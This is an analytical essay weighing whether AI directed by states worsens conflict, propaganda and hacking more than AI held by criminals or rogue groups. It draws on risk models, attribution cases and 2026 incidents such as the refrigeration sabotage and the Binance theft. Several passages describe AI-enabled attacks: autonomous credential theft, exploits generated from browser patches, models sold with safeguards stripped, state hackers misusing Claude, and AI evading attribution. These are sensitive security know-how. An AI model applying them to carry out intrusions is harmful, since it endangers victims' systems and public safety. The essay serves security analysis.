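# Would AI Controlled by States Worsen Conflict, Propaganda and Cyberwarfare More Than AI in the Hands of Individuals or Rogue Groups?

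## The claim and the argument for it

AI is state-directed when a government decides how it is used, whether the government owns the system, buys it, rents it or works through others. Armies use it to find targets and plan operations, intelligence services use it to break into computers, and propaganda offices use it to write and spread messages. Much the same technology is available to non-state actors, meaning any person or organisation that does not act for a government, from large companies to lone criminals. Some writers on security think advanced AI is most dangerous in the hands of governments, because governments have rivals, armies, propaganda services and hacking units. Others are more afraid of rogue groups, which are non-state actors that set out to do serious harm. These groups are numerous and often hard to find, and threats of punishment do not reliably stop them.

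### Two claims

People in this debate tend to conflate two claims. The intensification claim is that state-directed AI makes conflict, propaganda and cyberwarfare worse. The comparative claim is that it does more harm than the same AI would in the hands of individuals or rogue groups.

Suppose a government gives its hacking unit an AI agent, a system that uses software tools to carry out multi-step tasks by itself, and the unit goes from shutting down two of a rival country's power stations a year to shutting down four. The intensification claim is true in this case. Now suppose the developer had instead published the agent as an open-weight model, one whose files anyone can download and run without the developer's supervision, and several hundred extortion gangs had used it to shut down forty. The comparative claim is then false, even though the government's use of the agent still doubled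 the number of shutdowns it caused.

So even extensive evidence that states misuse AI is relevant mainly to the intensification claim. Anyone defending the comparative claim also has to estimate what individuals and rogue groups would do with equally good systems, and much of that has not happened yet.

### A common measure of harm

Comparing a few powerful actors with a great many weak ones calls for a measure that covers both. Risk analysts commonly use this one:

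expected harm = number of actors × attempts per actor × chance of success × severity

"Expected" here means averaged over possible outcomes, so a one-in-a-hundred chance of 10,000 deaths counts as 100 deaths. In *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse*, Murray, Quarks and colleagues (2025) built nine models of cyberattacks on these four factors. One model covers ransomware gangs of about ten people, who lock a small firm's files and demand payment. For a world without useful AI, the researchers assumed about 200 such gangs, each making about 200 attempts a year (with a plausible range of 75 to 500), and gave each attempt roughly a 10% chance of technical success. That makes about 4,000 successful break-ins a year, and multiplying this number by the damage from each gives the expected yearly damage.

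Because the four factors multiply, an AI system that raised each by half would raise expected harm about fivefold. Small gains also compound within one of the factors, the chance of success, because an attack usually needs every step to work. A five-step attack has a 33% chance of success if each step has an 80% chance of working, and a 59% chance if each has a 90% chance. Uplift is the term for how much more an actor can do with AI than without it.

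Murray and colleagues graded attackers from hobbyists up to the most capable states and found no consistent pattern of AI helping amateurs more than professionals, or the reverse. AI raised the estimated harm in seven of their nine scenarios, through different factors in different cases. It would not be safe to rely on this finding, though, because language models playing the part of experts supplied most of the estimates, and the AI systems date from 2025. In the one scenario that human experts also judged, the humans expected a much larger increase. Murray and colleagues themselves advise against using the exact numbers for decisions.

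The formula has limits that matter for this subject. Murray, Barrett and colleagues (2025), in *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling*, designed their version for dangers such as cyberattacks, biological weapons and manipulation, and do not claim that it suits diffuse harms that cascade over time. An arms race and a slow loss of public trust both look like diffuse harms, so for them the four factors work better as a checklist than as a calculation. Dollars and deaths can also be counted, while a people's loss of political freedom has no agreed price, and a calculation that leaves it out will understate the harm from state-controlled AI.

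The harms caused by states and by others also overlap. In *Non-Great-Power Conflict and AI Risk*, Kempkey, Boddy and Ge-Wang (2026) studied how civil wars, proxy wars and conflicts with non-state groups can end in war between great powers. They calculated the danger by multiplying the rate of smaller conflicts by the chances that great powers join on opposing sides, that the conflict escalates (moves to more violent or more dangerous means), and that efforts to calm it fail. By that reasoning, the severity of a terrorist attack includes any chance that it sets two states against each other. They judged the direction of such effects but not their size, and did not compare them numerically with wars that great powers start directly.

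### Worse than what?

The claim that state-controlled AI is worse needs a point of comparison, and there are three candidates: a world without advanced AI, one in which private firms hold it, and one in which it is open to everyone. *Superintelligence Strategy* (Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang, 2025) rejects a voluntary halt to development, release without restrictions, and a single government-led project, which roughly match the first situation, the third, and state control itself. It argues that militaries want the capabilities a halt would forbid, that unrestricted release arms rogue actors, and that a government project aimed at supremacy provokes rivals.

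The natural baseline for the intensification claim is a world without advanced AI, because the uplift is the difference between that world and one with advanced AI. But this baseline is a poor guide to policy if nobody can create that world.

When private firms control the AI, the harm it does depends heavily on whom they allow to use it. Anterola, Ball and colleagues (2026), in *Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds*, treat the manner of release as a multiplier on harm. They set public access through the developer's own servers at 1. Access for screened customers falls below that, and open weights can exceed it, since users can copy the model, retrain it and strip out its safeguards. They applied this to a spring 2026 model that could sometimes carry out a simulated attack on a company network from start to finish. To keep the added cyber harm under $1 billion a year, a firm would have to cut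 the model's effective exposure to about 1.5% of what public access allows. The inputs are their own illustrative guesses, so the 1.5% deserves little trust. It is much harder to dispute that the same model can do very different amounts of harm under different terms of access.

Releasing an AI system openly makes it available to governments too, and no realistic arrangement would give it to rogue groups while keeping it from states. Open release therefore normally adds the harm done by others to the harm done by states. It could still be better overall if wide access helped defenders more than attackers, or if it removed a lead that frightened other countries.

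Invented figures for cyberattacks in an imaginary region illustrate this dependence. In this example, private firms refuse to help any government carry out attacks, and a few criminals get past the firms' checks.

| Situation | Yearly harm by states | Yearly harm by criminals | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| No advanced AI | 5 units × 10 attempts × 20% × $100m = $1bn | 1,000 gangs × 20 attempts × 5% × $1m = $1bn | $2bn |
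| AI held by private firms | $1bn | 1,000 gangs × 25 attempts × 6% × $1m = $1.5bn | $2.5bn |
| AI under state direction only | 5 units × 20 attempts × 40% × $100m = $4bn | $1bn | $5bn |
| AI open to everyone | $4bn | 3,000 gangs × 40 attempts × 10% × $1m = $12bn | $16bn |

On these numbers, state control is worse than private control or no AI at all, but far better than openness. Small chances of disaster can change that ranking, though. Suppose exclusive state control also frightens a rival enough to create a 1% yearly chance of a war costing $2 trillion, and open release would remove that chance by leaving nobody with a lead. State control then has an expected cost of $25 billion a year, while openness still costs $16 billion. If open release also creates a 1% chance that somebody starts an equally costly epidemic, openness is again the more expensive option. Because rare disasters outweigh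 everyday hacking in both cases, much of the dispute is about wars and pandemics that have not occurred.

### The six premises

The argument that state-directed AI is the greater danger has six premises.

1. States have more means than others and are too weakly restrained. The means are money, staff, computing power, armed forces and legal authority over companies. The restraints include law, voters, the reluctance of officials and soldiers to carry out some orders, and deterrence, which prevents an attack by making the attacker expect to lose more than it gains.

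2. One state's AI moves its rivals to arm or strike. What a government does for its own safety can make its neighbour less safe, a situation known as the security dilemma. In the extreme case the neighbour chooses preventive war, a war begun now because the attacker expects to be weaker later. Belief may be enough. Karl Mueller, a contributor to Kreps, Brundage and colleagues (2025), *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security*, points out that fear of a rival's breakthrough could prompt an attack even if the breakthrough is a technical fantasy.

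3. AI in command and combat makes crises and wars harder to contain. The worry is mainly about time. Kempkey and colleagues attribute the successful handling of Cold War crises partly to the fact that leaders had hours in which to decide, and AI could take those hours away.

4. AI makes state propaganda more effective. This covers censorship and persuasion at home as well as influence operations, which are organised and usually covert efforts to change what a foreign or domestic public believes or does.

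5. AI makes state hacking more damaging. A cyber operation is any intrusion into or disruption of computer systems, whether for spying, theft or sabotage. Cyberwarfare is the narrower class of cyber operations by states that are meant to damage or disable.

6. Non-state actors with the same AI would do less harm.

The premises on rivalry, combat, propaganda and hacking each support the intensification claim separately, so if one or two of them were false, a narrower version of the claim could still be true. For instance, if AI added little to state propaganda, it might still make wars more likely. The premise about means and restraints explains why the added harm would be large and why nobody would stop it.

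The comparative claim rests on premise 6, since the other five premises do not imply it. Premise 6 nearly restates the claim, so the argument depends on the reasons given for that premise. Defenders can point out that a criminal gang has no army to automate and no rival power that will mobilise in response, and that even a gang with a good model lacks a state's staff and computing power. In the formula, states score high on chance of success and on severity.

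Critics point out that there are only about 200 states but vastly more people who might want to do harm. Most of those people have so far lacked the skill, but Hendrycks and colleagues argue that AI lowers that barrier for biological weapons and for attacks on power and water systems. Deterrence also works less well against them because it depends on attribution, which means finding out and showing who was behind an attack. The objection depends on whether AI narrows or widens the gap in capabilities between states and everyone else. If AI narrows the gap enough, premise 6 fails because non-state actors so greatly outnumber states.

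Attacks are also hard to classify because states often work through proxies, groups that act for a state while allowing it to deny the link. A proxy's attack should count as a state attack, and an investigator who mistakes the proxy for an ordinary gang will make governments look safer than they are.

### Three opposed verdicts

Dario Amodei, who heads the AI company Anthropic, judged in *The Adolescence of Technology* (January 2026) that the misuse of AI to wield or seize power, probably by larger and more established actors, is more worrying than its misuse for destruction by individuals and small groups, and "likely substantially more so". When considering destruction alone, he fears small actors more, because they are the most numerous threat wherever attack is easier than defence.

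In September 2025, in the volume by Kreps and colleagues, the political scientist James Fearon guessed that the most worrying effect of highly capable AI on national security would be "the democratization of WMDs and mass subversion". He meant that weapons of mass destruction and the power to undermine whole societies would spread to individuals, non-state groups and groups with ambiguous ties to states. He was "slightly less concerned" about states using chemical, biological or radiological weapons, because deterrence and arms control can restrain states.

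In March 2025, Hendrycks and colleagues argued that rival states and rogue actors are both grave threats and need different responses. They proposed that states deter one another's bids for dominance by threatening to sabotage the AI projects behind them, and that states work together to keep advanced chips and dangerous models away from terrorists.

These verdicts are less opposed than they look because they are based on different harms. Amodei and Fearon both consider small actors the greater danger when it comes to mass killing, but they disagree about how much power AI could give a government. Amodei thinks a government with a large enough lead in AI might permanently subdue other countries or its own population. Fearon expects nuclear weapons to keep protecting the states that have them, and calls it "fanciful" that AI could bring huge majorities to believe whatever its master wanted.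 Anyone who accepts Fearon's view has much less reason to accept Amodei's ranking, and less still if they give little weight to lost liberty. Amodei also counts AI companies among the larger actors, so even the verdict most favourable to the comparative claim is not about states alone.

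## When AI counts as controlled by a state

A state clearly controls an AI model that its army trains and uses to plan air strikes. State control is less clear when a criminal gang uses a downloaded model and the local police leave the gang alone because it robs only foreigners. Governments gain the use of AI in at least six ways, which differ in who picks the target, who can stop the use and who is responsible for the harm.

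### Six forms of control

| What the state does | Who picks the target | Who can stop the use | Who answers for it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Builds and runs the AI | Officials | Their superiors, and courts or parliaments with real power | The state |
| Compels a firm by law | Officials | The same people; the firm only by winning in court or dragging its feet | The state; the firm can plead that it had no choice |
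| Buys access under the supplier's conditions | Officials, within the conditions | Officials and the supplier | The state for the act, the supplier for enforcing its terms |
| Sends agents to rent or steal access | Officials or the agents | The supplier, if it spots a rented account; no outsider once agents have copied the model | The state, if investigators can identify the agents |
| Pays contractors | Officials, or a contractor hoping for a sale | The paying agency, the contractor, and any supplier of the contractor's AI | The contractor's staff, if they travel abroad; the state usually denies the link |
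| Tolerates criminals who serve its ends | The criminals | The state's own police, who choose not to | The criminals, if they travel abroad; the state at most for failing to act |

The table is ordered from the tightest control over the AI system to the loosest, but freedom to choose targets follows a different order. A spy with a rented account can use the system against anyone until the supplier notices. Axios' *The age of AI-powered cyberattacks is here* (2025) described suspected Chinese state hackers using Anthropic's Claude in this way. A defence ministry with a signed contract may have agreed not to use the system for some purposes.

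Most governments cannot build a leading model, but a government that runs an open-weight model on its own computers has nearly as much control as if it had built the model. No supplier can monitor how the model is used or switch it off, so any limits on its use have to come from inside the state.

Democracies and autocracies both have laws that compel firms to help the state. China's National Intelligence Law of 2017 obliges organisations to support state intelligence work, and the US Defense Production Act lets the president put government orders ahead of a firm's other business. An American firm can challenge an order in courts that sometimes rule against the government, while a Chinese firm has little chance of winning such a challenge. But secrecy rules can keep the American public from learning that a dispute exists.

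Cases where a state merely tolerates private use of AI are the hardest to classify. International lawyers faced the same difficulty with armed groups long before AI. Under the articles on state responsibility that the UN's International Law Commission adopted in 2001, a state is responsible for private people who act on its instructions or under its direction or control. The International Court of Justice had set a demanding test in *Nicaragua v. United States* (1986), which required proof that the state had effective control of the operations in question. The United States had financed, trained and equipped the contra rebels, but the court did not hold it responsible for their abuses because that proof was missing. A state that knowingly lets others attack foreigners from its territory can still breach a separate duty, which the court recognised in the *Corfu Channel* case in 1949.

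A similar distinction applies to AI. A government directs the AI if it chose the target or set the task, but merely tolerating its use is not enough. A gang the government tolerates becomes a proxy once officials give it targets or protect it in return for particular jobs. This distinction is hard to apply in practice because outsiders rarely see the conversations that would show whether an official named a target.

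### When the supplier sets conditions

Anthropic supplied Claude to the US defence department, which the Trump administration calls the Department of War, but refused to allow unrestricted military use. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, feared mass surveillance and autonomous armed drones, according to *Judge says Pentagon's measures against Anthropic were 'illegal and baseless'* (Huamani, 2026). In February 2026 the government labelled Anthropic a "supply chain risk", a term for suppliers whose products might endanger government systems. President Donald Trump and Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth said the company was endangering national security. OpenAI made its own deal with the department within hours.

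The government also ordered federal agencies to cut ties with Anthropic and told military contractors not to do even unrelated business with it (Popular AI, 2026, *The Pentagon can stop buying Claude*). Anthropic sued in March. On 27 August Rita Lin, a federal judge in California, ruled that the Pentagon may drop Claude and choose another supplier but may not punish the company for its terms and its criticism. Lin found that the measures came from "a desire to make a public example out of Anthropic" and that there was no articulable basis for believing the company would sabotage its model.

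A second court disagreed. On 25 September a panel of the federal appeals court in Washington voted two to one to uphold a parallel designation of Anthropic as a supply chain risk (Stanciuc, 2026, *Appeals court upholds Pentagon supply chain risk label on Anthropic*). The majority found "ample support" for the Pentagon's view that keeping Claude in its systems was a security risk. Law360's *DC Circ. Anthropic Ruling Could Chill Contractor Speech* said the majority relied on a broad reading of the Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act. On 13 October Anthropic asked the full court to rehear the case (Constantin, 2026, *Anthropic asks the full appeals court to rehear its Pentagon case*). Its petition argued that the ruling gives the defence secretary "virtually unchecked power" over contractors, according to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Seeks D.C. Circuit Rehearing on Pentagon Label* (2026).

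The request was still open on 20 November, when Morse (2026) wrote in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?* that the full court would probably take the case. Since 2018, that court has reversed rulings in favour of the executive in three major cases. For now, one court has struck down the wider campaign against Anthropic, but another has left a label in place.

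Throughout the dispute the department kept its power to choose targets. Anthropic withheld permission to use one product for certain tasks, but the department could look for the same abilities elsewhere. A supplier's conditions therefore restrain a government only if rival suppliers impose similar ones, or if the supplier's model is much better than the alternatives. Open-weight models, which can be downloaded, weaken the restraint further. *AI-powered cybercrime is getting easier* (Axios, 2026) reported in July that these models were approaching the hacking abilities of the leading commercial ones.

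The penalties matter more than the lost contract. If a government may cut a company off from other customers for refusing a use of its AI, buying access comes close to compulsion, even if no law requires the company to comply. Law360 predicts that the appeals ruling will make contractors more careful about disputing with the department in public. That would also make it harder for the public to judge what uses suppliers allow.

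The government also has a serious argument. Voters can remove a president but not the head of an AI company, and an army that depends on a model has reason to worry that the supplier might restrict its use during an operation. The two courts disagree largely over whether Anthropic's conduct gave any grounds for that worry.

### Hired hackers and a state that steals

In February 2024 somebody posted several hundred internal files from i-Soon, a Chinese hacking contractor, on GitHub, including contracts, price lists and staff chats. The firm competed for fairly small police and intelligence contracts, and its employees complained about their pay. In March 2025 US prosecutors charged eight i-Soon employees and two Chinese police officers. The prosecutors said the firm had dealt with at least 43 offices of China's police and state security ministries, and had charged roughly $10,000 to $75,000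 for each email inbox it broke into.

The prosecutors say officials ordered some of the break-ins, while i-Soon carried out others on its own initiative and then tried to sell the data. The ordered break-ins count as state-directed under any reasonable definition. In the others, i-Soon chose the targets itself, but with a government customer in mind.

AI could lead contractors to do more work on speculation, without any official having asked for it. If a stolen inbox has a one-in-twenty chance of selling for $10,000, the attempt is worth $500 on average to the contractor, who profits only if the break-in costs less than that. An AI agent that cut the cost to $50 would make many more people worth hacking. Contractors can sell propaganda on similar terms, and leaked papers from the Chinese firm GoLaxy describe AI tools for propaganda.

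North Korea is difficult to classify for a different reason, because its hackers steal money as criminals do. On 29 October 2026 thieves moved about $6.36 billion out of Binance, the world's largest cryptocurrency exchange, in about 20 minutes. Binance suspected that the attacker had submitted unauthorised withdrawals through an engineer's compromised laptop, according to *Binance hit by record $6.3 billion crypto hack, scrambles to freeze funds* (Martin, 2026). Binance promised to cover the losses. Tether and Circle, which issue digital currencies, froze nearly $1.57 billion and more than $800 million respectively, according to *Hackers steal $6.3 bil. from Binance in record heist* (Reuters, 2026).

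Private firms attributed the theft to North Korea. Chainalysis and TRM Labs, which trace cryptocurrency payments, both expressed high confidence within about a day, while CBS News' *$6.3 billion Binance hack was likely work of North Korea* called the link only "likely". These early accounts do not establish that AI played any role, so the theft can help test what counts as state control, but it is not evidence that AI makes attackers more capable.

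If the firms are right, the theft counts as an act of a state. Motive is a poor test of control, since a government that picks a target and keeps the money has directed the operation just as much as one that wants to cause a blackout. Motive still affects how much harm results. UN investigators have long reported that North Korea pays for weapons programmes partly with stolen cryptocurrency, which a private gang would be unlikely to do. The government can also shelter its thieves from arrest.

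The year's cybercrime totals will make either criminals or states look far more dangerous depending on which group the Binance theft is attributed to, so this one theft can decide which group ranks higher.

### The refrigeration attacks

On the night of 11 October 2026, attackers changed the defrost settings on refrigeration controllers at about 700 French sites, mostly supermarkets. Food spoiled, and at least 15 fires started, according to CERT-FR's *Activités cyber offensives menées par des acteurs iraniens liés au CGRI* (2026), a report from the French government's computer emergency team. The attackers also reached several small hydroelectric plants, with moderate effects. A second wave in early November hit businesses in at least 11 European countries and three French blood service sites.

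*How AI is enabling faster, more dangerous cyber warfare* (Sabin, 2026) described state-backed hackers finding ways to wage war at remarkable speed and scale. But there is no clear evidence that AI was used in the refrigeration attacks, and the attackers had little need for it. *European Refrigeration Systems Cyber Sabotage* (DomainTools Investigations, 2026) found that the controllers were reachable from the internet with default passwords and settings, and called the method "trivial" and within reach of any individual who came across the machines.

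Because the method was so simple, many groups could have carried out the attacks. Suspicion fell first on Russia, and the Kremlin called the idea "absurd". On 4 November two Russian-aligned hacktivist groups (hackers who say they act for a political cause) claimed the attacks in a video, but the details in it were already public. Five days later France blamed Shahid Kaveh, a hacking unit of Iran's Islamic Revolutionary Guard Corps. Iranian officials called the accusation "baseless and biased", according to ABC News' *What to know about 'unprecedented' cyberattacks on refrigerators in France* (2026). Romania's national cybersecurity director did not suspect a state.

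The French report covers only the October attacks, not the November wave (Martin, 2026, *France blames Iran for fridge cyberattacks, says some caused fires*). When the November wave began, a spokesperson for Belgium's cybersecurity centre said that "it may never be possible to identify" the attackers (Martin, 2026, *Second wave of suspected cyberattacks hits supermarket freezers across Europe*).

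If France is right about October, the attack was a government operation that looked like the work of amateurs. CERT-FR reported that Shahid Kaveh runs several invented hacktivist groups, including CyberAv3ngers, that publicly claim some of its attacks. The unit therefore poses as political activists more than as criminals, but a victim faces the same difficulty either way.

### How attribution works

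Investigators usually start by identifying which computers the attackers used, what software they ran and how they got in. They group attacks that share these features into an intrusion set, a collection of tools, methods and infrastructure that stays recognisable over time. Then they try to link the intrusion set to an organisation and finally to whoever gave the order, though this last link is often missing. Kommersant's *Le Figaro* (2026), relaying the French newspaper's sources, noted that it was not known who had ordered the refrigeration attacks.

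Governments also make a political decision about whether to name a culprit, because doing so has diplomatic consequences. In July 2026 France and the EU formally blamed a centre of Russia's security service, the FSB, for spying on French entities, while French specialists published the technical evidence in CERT-FR's *Targeting and Compromise of French Entities Using the Turla Intrusion Set* (2026). Intelligence Online's *Comment Paris a attribué à Téhéran la cyberattaque sur ses supermarchés* (2026) described secret exchanges at the top of the French state before it accused Iran of a cyberattack on French supermarkets. France then summoned the Iranian ambassador and said it would seek European sanctions, and Paris prosecutors requested arrest warrants for leaders of the accused unit.

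A clue is weaker evidence of who carried out an attack when other attackers often leave the same clue. Suppose investigators think there is a 50% chance that a certain state agency was responsible. They then find a tool that the agency uses in 80% of its attacks and other attackers use in 10% of theirs. The probability that the agency did it rises to 89%. If the tool spreads until others use it in 60% of their attacks, finding it raises the probability only to 57%.

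By that standard, the four clues that France published are uneven.

- The attackers found their targets with FOFA, a search engine for internet-connected devices. Shahid Kaveh often uses it, but so can anyone else.
- Investigators found traces of Farsi on the attackers' infrastructure. An impostor could have planted them.
- CyberbanNews, an outlet that CERT-FR links to the unit, publicised the attack on 13 October. A propaganda outlet might do that for an attack by somebody else.
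- The attackers used the same infrastructure in the same period to scan industrial equipment made by Schneider Electric, with a technique that the unit had used since at least April.

The scanning is the strongest of the four pieces of evidence, although it relies on a standard industrial protocol. French intelligence may well have stronger evidence that it cannot publish without exposing its sources. The public evidence against Iran for the October incident is better than the hacktivists' claim, which added nothing new, but it falls well short of proof.

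Proxies make it harder to link the people who carry out an attack to the government behind them. Investigators can trace an attack to the right office building and still find only a private company there. Outsiders learned the details of i-Soon's government work only after the company's own files leaked. Proxies also let a government see how an operation turns out before deciding whether to claim or disown it.

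### Whether AI makes attribution harder

Several older clues to an attacker's identity are less useful when the attacker uses AI. A language model can write fluently in most languages, so it can remove the errors that reveal a foreign author or insert misleading ones. It can also rewrite malicious code for every attack, which makes the code harder to match with earlier cases.

Skill is also becoming weaker evidence of state involvement, which investigators have often inferred when an operation seemed too difficult for anyone else. *The terrifying rise of AI hacking tools* (Sabin, 2026) described widely available AI tools that help hackers break into company networks within hours, so speed and persistence no longer point as clearly to a government. An analysis in Lawfare, a US publication on law and security, concluded that automation makes attackers more efficient, especially less capable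 ones, but found little evidence that it makes operations more effective. If that is correct, an unusually large effect may still point to a state.

AI can also leave evidence. A hacker who uses a commercial model sends every instruction to the supplier's computers, and the supplier also has the account's log-in times and payment details. These records can show what the attacker was trying to do, which investigators could seldom learn from a victim's network alone. Anthropic uncovered the suspected Chinese campaign because the hackers were using its service.

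Attackers can avoid leaving those records by running an open-weight model themselves. They can also buy a model with its safeguards removed, or an AI hacking service, from the underground markets that Axios described in July. AI will therefore probably make careless attackers easier to catch and careful ones harder to identify. Capable intelligence services are mostly careful, so the net effect is likely to favour states that want to hide. This is an inference from how the tools work, and too few cases have been publicly solved to test it properly.

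### How far the line holds

Defining state control by whether officials choose the target works fairly well. Officials choose it when the state runs the AI, compels a firm, buys access or sends agents to rent it. Contractors have to be classified job by job, and criminals whom a state tolerates count as non-state actors until there is evidence that officials gave them tasks. The definition works much less well for classifying real attacks, because the evidence often doesn't show who chose the target.

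People can mistake a state's proxy for an ordinary gang, and they can also blame a state for a crime it had no part in. A company that left a default password in place may prefer to blame a powerful foreign government, and governments have their own reasons to accuse a rival.

One remedy is to make the comparison twice, counting the doubtful cases first as the work of states and then as the work of others, and to trust the ranking only if it is the same both times. Suppose hacking causes $100 million in damage, and investigators can firmly assign $40 million to states and $35 million to criminals. The remaining $25 million could put either group ahead, so the comparison is inconclusive. If investigators can instead assign $60 million to states and $15 million to criminals, states stay ahead even if criminals caused all the remaining damage.

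Comparisons between state and non-state AI are least reliable for hacking and covert propaganda, where proxies are common and the culprits hide. They are much more reliable when based on powers that only governments normally have. A proxy can break into a power company, but it does not command a nuclear arsenal, censor a country's internet or set off an arms race by buying more computers. Experiments that give the same AI to skilled, well-funded teams and to amateurs also avoid the problem of identifying who was behind a real attack, since they measure what resources add.

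## Means, motives and restraints of states, criminals and terrorists

If an intelligence agency and a small extortion gang run the same AI model, the agency will usually get more out of it, because it has staff, money and secrets that the gang lacks. The case against state-directed AI rests on that advantage and on the claim that too little restrains the governments that have it. Governments do escape some of the restraints that hold criminals back, but AI may supply some of what criminals and terrorists lack.

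### What a state adds to the same model

Computing power determines how many copies of a model an actor can run at once. Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*, reported that 72% of the AI computing power added worldwide since 2022 has gone to the United States and about 10% to China. Private firms own most of it, so how much a government can use depends on its budget and its legal power over those firms.

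Small actors can now develop cyberattacks for little money. Mozilla's Firefox browser has over 200 million users, and its developers publish security fixes before users receive the updates. In *Open-weight AI models can exploit the patch gap*, Lee (2026) used GLM 5.3, an open-weight model, to work backwards from such fixes and produce working attacks on six versions of the browser for roughly $1,000 each.

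A bigger budget helps mainly against hard targets. If each break-in attempt costs $1,000, a gang with $50,000 can make 50 attempts and a state with $5 million can make 5,000. Against a neglected company network where each attempt has a 10% chance of success, the gang has a 99% chance of getting in at least once, so the state's extra attempts add almost nothing. Against a well-guarded network where each attempt has a 0.1% chance, the gang's chance of getting in is 5% and the state's is 99%. The calculation assumes that defenders learn nothing from failed attempts, so it exaggerates the state's advantage.

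States have some advantages that criminals and terrorists cannot buy. Their spies can find out details that are missing from the public text used to train AI models, such as how engineers wired a particular power station. Stuxnet, a program that probably wrecked about 1,000 Iranian uranium centrifuges around 2010, relied on detailed knowledge of a single plant, and most investigators attribute it to the United States and Israel. States can also wait years before acting, while a gang that has to pay its members every month would find it difficult to do so. In February 2024, US agencies said that Volt Typhoon, a hacking group they attribute to China, had kept hidden access to some American infrastructure networks for at least five years.

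### How far AI closes the gap

The best evidence that AI helps weaker actors catch up comes from hacking. Google's *GTIG AI Threat Tracker* (2026) describes an attacker, probably a criminal, who broke into an organisation's cloud systems, then used a coding chatbot, a prompt and a set of written instructions to plan, build and run a mass theft of login details in under six hours. According to SiliconANGLE's *Google says attackers used AI agents to steal credentials* (2026), the AI system collected thousands of credentials, fixing its own errors and switching internet addresses without an operator.

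SecurityWeek's *AI Is Giving Lesser-Resourced Attackers Nation-State-Level Reach, Google Warns*, an account of the same findings, makes the comparison with states. The comparison is fair for speed and scale. But the campaign did not require years of hidden access or inside knowledge of a particular plant, so it provides little evidence of whether criminals can now do the most damaging things that states do.

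One of Google's findings supports the view that criminals are catching up. The criminal's system worked, while a suspected Chinese espionage group was still trying to build an automated intrusion system with Gemini, Google's own model, when Google disabled its accounts. But Google mainly sees attackers who use its products or whose victims call in its investigators, so its sample probably misses the most careful state operations.

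In September Google had not yet seen anyone use a fully autonomous attack system against a real target. By 16 November it had changed its assessment, as the title of its announcement, *The era of autonomous attacks has arrived* (2026), shows. The announcement also promoted Google's own AI defences, so its claim calls for some caution. So does the open letter covered in August by Axios' *OpenAI, Anthropic issue dire cyber threat warning* (2026), in which OpenAI, Anthropic, Microsoft and more than 100 other companies warned that AI was making sophisticated hacking cheaper and that organisations had only months to prepare. Some of the signatories sell security products.

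How soon small actors get a new ability depends partly on how far open-weight models lag behind the best commercial ones. *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026) measures this lag by finding the first day on which a publicly available closed model had matched the best open-weight model's score. On 3 December 2026, the best open-weight model, China's Kimi K3.1 Pro, was 93 days behind, and the best American one was 177 days behind. Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) put the general lag at about 4.4 months in September, based on the length of the tasks that models can complete.

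The lag is longer in hacking. Barry, in *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber*, measured it in October on a scale that combines several cybersecurity tests. In July, the UK government's AI Security Institute had estimated four to seven months, down from six to ten through most of 2025 (*Kimi K3.1 Pro performs comparably to Claude Mythos 5*, 2026). A criminal who waits about half a year can therefore get roughly the hacking ability that leading firms sell today, without a supplier monitoring its use, and nobody can recall a model once its developer has released the files.

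These figures compare public products. Raschka notes that laboratories may have reached the same scores earlier with private models, so a government with access to those models could have a larger lead over a gang than the lag between public products. Most governments have no such access, and some depend on the same open-weight models as gangs.

Codebreaking is a more surprising case, because intelligence agencies led the field for decades. Mathematicians at GCHQ, the British signals intelligence agency, worked out public-key encryption in the early 1970s, a few years before academics did, and Britain kept their work secret until 1997. In July 2026 Anthropic's researchers used an AI model to find a serious weakness in HAWK, a proposed digital signature method, and a new attack on a reduced version of AES, a widely used cipher. They published both in *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with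 Claude* (2026) because neither attack affected systems in use.

On 5 December, Anthropic (2026) and OpenAI announced more sensitive discoveries. While testing unreleased models, each had separately found mathematical weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet. They had first told the US government and consulted it closely on what to disclose and when. They withheld their methods and restricted access to the findings. The firms say the weaknesses pose no immediate threat to the public and do not affect the newer US standards for post-quantum cryptography. Both say they will move their own systems to those standards by mid-2027.

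Private firms thus found weaknesses in encryption that people once expected only a few intelligence agencies to find, although an agency may have found them earlier and kept quiet. A government learned of them before the public did, and governments are better placed than gangs to exploit them. An agency that has stored years of intercepted messages could read some of them if an attack on the encryption became practical, and few gangs have such an archive. Anthropic and OpenAI pointed out that "American labs are not the only research labs", so other governments may make the same discoveries.

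### Absolute and relative uplift

An actor's absolute uplift is the number of extra attacks it can carry out with AI. Its relative uplift is the factor by which AI multiplies its attacks. The two measures can rank the same actors very differently.

| Actor | Intrusions a year without AI | With AI | Absolute uplift | Relative uplift |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One state unit | 100 | 300 | 200 | 3 times |
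| One criminal | 2 | 20 | 18 | 10 times |
| 1,000 such criminals | 2,000 | 20,000 | 18,000 | 10 times |

AI gives the state unit far more additional intrusions than it gives any single criminal, but it gives the thousand criminals together 90 times as many as the unit. AI adds more harm in the unit's hands only if the unit's average intrusion does more than 90 times as much damage as a criminal's. If a criminal intrusion costs the victim $50,000, a state intrusion would have to cost more than $4.5 million on average.

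That threshold depends heavily on the assumptions. Several governments run hacking units, and with ten such units the threshold falls from 90 to 9. It falls further, to 4.5, if half of the criminals' extra break-ins hit companies that other gangs have already robbed and so cause no new damage. But cheap AI could attract people who had never tried crime, and with 10,000 criminals the threshold for ten state units would return to 90.

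Averages are also unreliable here because the damage from state intrusions is so uneven, with most of them being spying. Suppose 199 of one unit's 200 extra intrusions copy documents, causing $100,000 of harm each, and the other blacks out a region, causing $2 billion. The unit then adds about $2.02 billion of harm, compared with the criminals' $900 million. If the blackout fails, the unit adds only about $20 million. Past losses are a poor guide to how often such attacks would succeed, partly because states prepare many that they never launch.

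Relative uplift, the gain AI gives attackers compared with what they could do before, is a poor measure of total harm, but it helps identify new attackers. Someone whom AI enables to carry out a first attack adds only one to the total. One more attack makes little difference if it steals passwords, but a great deal if it could start an epidemic.

### What each of them wants

Governments mostly want to stay in power, hold or gain territory, learn secrets and weaken rivals. They seldom want destruction for its own sake, since they gain little from trading with or ruling a ruined country. But they will accept enormous destruction to win, and they have the means to cause it.

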